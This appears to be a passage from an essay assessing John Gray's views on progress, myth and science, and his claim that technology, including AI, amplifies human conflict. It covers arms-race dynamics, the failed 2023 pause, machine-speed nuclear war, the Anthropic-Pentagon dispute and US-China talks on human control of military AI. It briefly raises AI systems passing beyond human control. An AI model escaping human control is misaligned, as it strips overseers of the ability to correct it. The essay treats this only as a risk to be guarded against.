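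Gray gave his best answer to Ash, calling a project utopian if people can know in advance, with reasonable confidence, that it cannot succeed. Gradual reform can therefore be utopian too, if groups have irreconcilable aims or if the country lacks the stable institutions that Gray also mentioned to Cowen. His example is central Europe between the world wars. The writer Arthur Koestler, who lived through those years, angrily told a British critic that it had been normal there to fear losing one's savings or hearing a knock on the door at night. By Gray's definition, a moderate who spent 1932 drafting improvements to the German constitution was as unrealistic as any revolutionary.

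This is a serious point, and it makes "utopian" more than an insult. But it also commits Gray to judging each reform by its circumstances, and he told Ash that gradual improvement had succeeded in "a few very fortunate regimes" such as Britain and America. He was describing improvements that passed from one generation to the next, which he elsewhere says cannot happen in politics. King is therefore right about ordinary reform in stable countries, though reformers there often forget, as Gray says, how unusual their position is.

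### *The Silence of Animals*: Conrad's trading post

In *The Silence of Animals*, Gray focuses less on whether belief in progress is true than on what it does for the people who hold it. One of his main examples is Joseph Conrad's 1897 story "An Outpost of Progress", which The National Interest's *The Fallacy of Human Freedom* retells at length. Two Belgian traders, Kayerts and Carlier, run a remote station in the Congo. Their African clerk sells the station's workers to slave traders in exchange for ivory. The two men are shocked but accept the tusks, and they think more highly of themselves after reading old newspapers that praise colonialists for bringing light to the dark places of the earth. Then the supply steamer fails to come. They quarrel over some sugar, and Kayerts shoots Carlier, then hangs himself from the cross on a grave as the steamer finally arrives.

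Gray draws two lessons from the story. The first resembles the lesson of Kolyma. In a passage from the book reproduced on the blog How to Save the World, Conrad writes that courage and principles belong "not to the individual but to the crowd", which trusts in its institutions and its police. The second is that people depend on the myth even while it helps them do wrong. The newspapers make it easier for Kayerts to live with slave-trading, and he breaks down when he can no longer believe them. Gray thinks most people today would feel a similar despair if they stopped hoping that the future can be better than the past.

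Conrad had worked on a Congo river steamer in 1890, so he knew what he was describing, but he also chose how the story ended. In the real Congo, the British consul Roger Casement reported on the atrocities in 1904, and campaigners pressed King Leopold II of Belgium, who owned the colony, until he gave it up in 1908. Forced labour continued under the Belgian state, though the worst of the terror was over. Conrad wrote to Casement that it was as if the moral clock had gone back many hours. The remark expresses Gray's view well, but Conrad was trying to help the reformers.

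### Koestler and the need for myth

Koestler was a communist for most of the 1930s, and the Los Angeles Review of Books lists his account of Soviet communism as part of Gray's evidence that faith in progress does harm. Gray told Ash that Koestler accepted famine and dictatorship for a while as necessary for a better world, and that the suffering "produced absolutely nothing".

Gray told Hackworth an anecdote from Koestler's memoirs. At a communist meeting about transport under socialism, someone remarked that there would still be accidents and that a child might get run over. After a long silence, another person answered that in a fully developed socialist transport system there would be no accidents. Gray calls this a myth in the same sense that he calls progress an illusion.

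Gray thinks the need for such beliefs comes from knowing that we will die. King asks how a better world could console anyone for that, since it will not bring the dead back. Gray would probably answer (this is again a reconstruction) that people want to belong to a story that continues after them. In *The Silence of Animals* he writes that when truth and meaning conflict, "it is meaning that wins", and he expects people who abandon one myth to adopt another. He therefore recommends the older religions, which at least do not promise to abolish suffering in this world.

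In her review of the book, also titled *The Silence of Animals*, Shahidha Bari (2013) wonders whether people live with fictions "simply because we can", knowingly and by choice, and not because they are too weak to face reality. Koestler is also an awkward example for Gray, because he changed his mind. By the end of the 1930s he had accepted the truth and left the Communist Party, though it meant considerable personal loss. In his novel *Darkness at Noon* he passed on what he had learned to readers who had never been to a communist meeting.

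### Science as a makeshift

In 2003 Gray insisted to Hackworth that progress in science was "just a fact". King notices that Gray is less sure ten years later. In *The Silence of Animals* Gray says that science has become "a channel for myths". This is compatible with his earlier view that science accumulates and ethics and politics do not, because someone can turn the theory of evolution into a story about the ascent of man without making the theory any less true. But twenty pages later he describes science and myth alike as "makeshifts that humans erect as shelters from a world they cannot know". The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books quotes him as denying that science differs from myth by being "literally true", and asks whether Gray's case against progress is then just another metaphor.

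Gray can save the contrast by saying that science accumulates the power to predict and control. This is a reconstruction, but it fits his argument from human power in the *Daedalus* essay. Science has a record of prediction and control that myths cannot match. For example, engineers still use Newton's mechanics to send probes to other planets, even though Einstein showed that it is not exactly right.

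Gray also relies on science for the truth about people. RTÉ quotes his claim that the end result of scientific progress is "to show the impossibility of progress in civilisation". But if science is only a makeshift shelter from an unknowable world, it cannot establish this.

### Rational enough for science

Gray writes in the same book that scientific inquiry may embody reason, but that it shows humans "are not rational animals". King answers that they are rational enough to have science. He would ask how rational they are, and whether they can build institutions that encourage their reason and restrain their worse impulses. According to First Things' *Humanist myths*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel likewise complained that Gray offers no explanation of how human minds created scientific knowledge.

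Gray's best reply is probably that science can catch errors even if scientists aren't especially rational, which is also the reply he needs against Tallis. But this point helps King, who is asking for political institutions that catch errors in the same way.

Road safety, the subject that silenced Koestler's comrades, is a good example. About 8,000 people died on British roads in 1966 and about 1,600 a year do now, although there is far more traffic. Parliament brought in breath tests and made people wear seat belts, while engineers built safer cars and roads. These measures worked without drivers becoming wiser and without anyone promising to end accidents.

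Gray could fairly say that road deaths are an easy case, because nobody powerful wants more of them. King accepts that another Hitler could sweep away all the rights people have won, and says this makes the fight for justice necessary.

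## Why Gray expects technology and AI to intensify human conflict

People build weapons, unlike cars, to use or threaten to use against one another. In the *Daedalus* essay, Gray writes that the most predictable by-product of scientific progress is more intense war. He thinks new technical power generally enlarges the conflicts people already have and does not resolve them. A convenient name for this thesis is the amplification claim. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

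1. Growing knowledge gives people more power.
2. They use this power for aims they already have.
3. Those aims conflict.
4. So new power raises the stakes of their conflicts.

Step 4 follows if "stakes" means the damage people can do when they fight, but it does not follow that they will fight more often or that more of them will die. Both sides may be too afraid of a terrible weapon to use it, and new knowledge may provide more of whatever they were fighting over. Step 3 also holds for only some aims. Nearly everyone wants fewer infants to die, and vaccines serve that aim without setting people against each other. Gray therefore needs evidence that the harmful uses of new power tend to outweigh the rest.

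### Weapons and industry

Weapons of mass destruction are one of Gray's main examples. He writes that governments want them because of political conflicts they cannot settle, and can get them because scientific knowledge spreads. Much of the physics needed to build them is publicly available.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, which made any quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union more dangerous. But the two countries never fought each other directly, probably in part because they feared those warheads. About 12,000 remain today. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, the kind of loss Gray expects, though neither country has returned to its 1980s numbers.

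*Straw Dogs*, quoted in Farnam Street's *John Gray*, makes the argument from history. Gray says that pogroms are as old as Christendom, but the Holocaust would have been impossible without railways, the telegraph and poison gas. Tyranny is old too, but Stalin and Mao needed modern transport and communications to run their camps. Gray concludes that humanity's worst crimes were possible only with modern technology.

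The claim that genocide requires modern technology is too strong. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists killed at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes and clubs. The killers relied mainly on local officials, militias and roadblocks, though radio broadcasts helped them. Modern technology does let a government murder people across a whole continent, as the Nazis did.

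Gray's other main example is industrialisation. He grants that science has raised living standards in rich countries, but he thinks the spread of industry to the rest of the world is setting off a struggle for scarce resources. He describes the Gulf War of 1991 as a conflict over control of oil, and in 2004 he expected more such wars, mainly over energy but also over fresh water.

### Technologies that make things less scarce

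Some technologies have ended struggles over resources. From 1879 Chile fought Bolivia and Peru for a desert rich in nitrates, which farmers needed for fertiliser and armies for explosives. Then the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and factories were using his process by 1913. Nobody has had much reason to fight over nitrates since, and the process now helps feed billions of people.

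The Haber process made fertiliser, but it also kept Germany supplied with explosives in the First World War after the British navy had cut off its nitrates from Chile. Haber directed the first large chlorine gas attack, at Ypres in 1915. His work illustrates well Gray's view that knowledge serves whatever aims people have. It also shows why the amplification claim is hard to test, because nobody can easily weigh the people fertiliser has fed against those explosives have killed.

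Gray allows for benefits of this kind. He writes that people may "temper, but cannot overcome" the effects of growing knowledge on unchanging needs, and in 2023 he said that AI could help people prevent pandemics and adapt to climate change. He doubts that relieving one shortage will make people less ready to fight over the next. His doubt is reasonable, but if technology can ease conflict as well as intensify it, we cannot tell from the four steps alone which effect will be larger.

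Gray is much less hopeful about the "era of abundance" that some in Silicon Valley promise. In his April 2026 *New Statesman* review, *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, he predicts that translators, solicitors and accountants will sink into poverty as farm labourers did when tractors replaced them, only faster. (He places the tractors in the Industrial Revolution, about a century too early.) He expects mass poverty and a new kind of revolutionary politics. This could happen even with abundance, since machines could produce more of everything while people who own no machines lose their wages. Whether those people became poor would then depend largely on taxes and welfare, which governments can change.

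### Why he thinks no pause will happen

Gray denies that humanity is a collective agent, so he thinks it cannot control technology, which *Straw Dogs* describes as "an event that has befallen the world". He applied this idea to AI in an August 2023 *New Statesman* review of James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

Gray (2023) begins *The human era is ending* with I. J. Good, a mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker. In 1965 Good argued that human survival depended on building an "ultra-intelligent machine" early. Such a machine could design still better machines, so people would never need to invent anything else. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He compared humans to lemmings and thought international competition would keep them from stopping the machines.

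Gray gives the same reason for thinking that nobody will pause AI development. In March 2023 Elon Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Gray saw "no chance of any pause", because companies compete for customers and states compete for power. A company that paused alone would lose ground to its rivals, as would a government that made its own companies pause. Each might prefer that everyone paused, but none could count on the others to do so.

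Gray was right about the letter, since the leading companies carried on. In 2026 he went further and wrote that "Global bans are unenforceable." This is false as a general rule. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, every country eventually joined, and the ozone layer is recovering. But chemists had substitutes ready, and no country lost a military advantage by giving up the old refrigerants. AI has no ready substitute, and giving it up would mean losing a military advantage, so Gray's forecast about AI is more convincing than his general claim about bans.

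Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed an international body to coordinate the last steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He accepts that the results could be disastrous if even one or two companies or countries refused to comply. Gray praises Hassabis for understanding the dangers and for declining to sign the letter. Gray sees more dignity in being a player than "in vainly trying to exit the game", even though he thinks the game may end in nuclear war.

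### Many gods

Gray does not expect the competition to produce a single global mind. In the 2023 essay he calls that idea a relic of monotheism and predicts something more like "Homer's world of warring gods". But a religious origin would not make the idea false, just as it would not make the belief in progress false. His account of rivalry gives him a better reason to reject it. If companies and states build AI to get ahead of one another, each will want a system that serves its own ends.

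But Good's argument suggests that if machines can design better machines, a developer with a small lead might turn it into an overwhelming one, even with many competitors. So far, several companies in the United States and China have powerful systems, as Gray would predict.

Gray most fears a war between AI systems that serve opposed states. He recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Gray thinks such interventions will become harder as computers take over more of the work. In the 2026 review he imagines a nuclear exchange at machine speed that kills billions of people. He thinks it would be more likely to destroy the machine minds than the human species, because data centres need electricity and fresh water. He pictures the survivors scavenging in the ruins.

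The claim that technology amplifies conflict is most persuasive here because it does not depend on machines turning against people. Two governments that already distrust each other would only need to hand decisions to machines for fear that the other side will be faster. An officer like Petrov might then no longer have time to doubt a warning.

### What counts as a problem

In his 2026 review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, Gray concentrates on the business plan that Hassabis wrote with his colleague Mustafa Suleyman. Gray dates the plan to 2020, but DeepMind was founded in 2010, soon after the 2008 financial crisis. In Mallaby's summary, the two men argued that society faced problems too complex for human brains and organisations, from stabilising capitalism to feeding a growing population, and that AGI was the solution.

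Gray objects that the plan takes for granted what the problems are. Bankers wanted to stabilise capitalism after the crisis, but socialists, populists and environmentalists thought the crisis showed the need for a different economic system, and that restoring the old one would lead to something worse. A machine that was brilliant at stabilising capitalism would have solved the bankers' problem while making it harder for socialists to replace the system.

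Assisted dying is an even clearer case. If it became normal, some people would think society had improved, because the dying would suffer less and have more say over their own deaths. Others would think it had become worse, because it had devalued lives that other people judged not worth living. Gray concludes that what counts as a problem is "a value judgement, not a matter of fact". More intelligence will not remove this disagreement, because complexity does not cause it.

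Gray applies his value pluralism to machines, and his central point is right. AI has recently solved famous problems in mathematics, where mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but people who disagree about assisted dying have no shared test of the right answer. An AGI could recommend a law on it, but someone who thinks the law devalues disabled people would have no reason to change their mind just because the AGI was intelligent.

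Still, Gray leaves out how much of such a dispute may be about facts. Some opponents of assisted dying fear that sick people will feel pressure to stop being a burden, and some supporters believe that palliative care often fails to control pain. Evidence could show either group that it was mistaken, and might help legislators write safeguards that more people would accept. Hunger was also on DeepMind's list, and hardly anyone disputes that hungry people need food. AGI might do a great deal of good on such problems before it reached the ones Gray has in mind.

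### A tool that changes its users

Gray says in both essays that AI is more than a tool. In 2026 he says that inventions such as electricity and the internet changed "human beings themselves" as well as their surroundings, with results that no one foresaw. He thinks AGI may change them at least as much. He makes a similar point in a review of a book by Paul Kingsnorth. The extract from the review in the blog post *What is still human in our lives lingers on in the interstices* describes people dealing more and more with machines and less with one another, and choosing their entertainment from whatever algorithms offer.

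This is a problem for the amplification claim, which assumes that people bring the same aims to each new technology. If technology changes people, it might also change what they fight about or how willing they are to fight.

Gray could reply that technology changes people's habits but not their needs. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening has a new habit, but he wants company just as his grandfather did. This reply would fit the *Daedalus* essay and may be true, but the change in habits could still affect how much people fight. In the 2023 essay, Gray complains that cyber-companions offer "frictionless friendship", which he thinks empties life of meaning. He may be right, but a man who replaces friends with cyber-companions also has fewer people to quarrel with.

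Nobody, including Gray, knows whether AI will make people more docile or more violent. He says himself that technologies change human life in ways people can never fully understand. He can fairly warn that nobody is steering the change towards peace. But if the effects are so unpredictable, he should be less sure that people will remain as quarrelsome as they are now.

Step 2 has another difficulty. Gray writes that AI systems are fast passing the point where humans can understand or control them. A machine beyond human control would no longer serve anyone's existing aims, so the amplification claim would not explain its danger. Gray does not separate this fear from his fear of machine-speed war, although the two call for different precautions. Governments can reduce the risk of machine-speed war by talking to their enemies, whereas keeping control of a machine is partly an engineering problem.

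### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Gray writes in a 2026 review that "there is no 'we' that could halt the process." Earlier in the review, he mentions that the AI company Anthropic is at odds with the Trump administration for refusing to remove ethical guardrails from its agreements with the defence department. He draws no lesson from the dispute, but it is a good test of his claim because a company was trying to restrain how a state used AI.

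Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. He met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

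A federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He points out that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

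So far the episode mostly supports Gray. A company tried to limit the military use of its product and lost the Pentagon as a customer. If a competitor accepts the Pentagon's terms, the refusal will have changed little except who supplies the software.

However, Hegseth demanded *lawful* uses, and Congress decides what is lawful. It could forbid both of the uses that Anthropic objected to, whoever supplied the model, much as in 2015 it restricted interrogators to the methods in the army manual. The dispute is partly about whether a company's managers or the elected government should set the limits, and someone who wants strict limits on military AI could side with the government on that question. Anthropic's defeat shows that one company could not impose restraint on its own, but leaves open whether a legislature could.

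### Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China are a better test, since Gray's argument relies heavily on rivalry between states. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

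ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But Wang Zichen, an analyst in Beijing, told its reporter that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Wang hopes officials can build political skill into arrangements that outlast the friendship of two leaders, but Gray doubts they can.

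Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But later in the same interview he said only that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

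A drone that picks its own target breaks the first rule but perhaps not the second. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is "involved" under both. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

None of this slows the development of AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Gray's prediction that rivalry would prevent a pause has held up well.

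But he was wrong if he meant that nobody can restrain AI. Rival governments cooperated against smallpox, and they can agree on a rule for AI so long as each gains when the other keeps it. Washington and Beijing both have an obvious interest in keeping the other's faulty software from killing their people. Such a rule is harder to keep than the rule of driving on one side of the road, because everyone can see a car in the wrong lane. Neither government can easily check how the other's officers use their computers, and the agreement will be worth little until they find a way to do so.

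It does have a precedent, though, because in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump has reversed many of Biden's policies, but according to Bessent he has now accepted a broader version of this one. If so, a small political gain has survived a change of president and grown, though two years is a very short time by Gray's standards.
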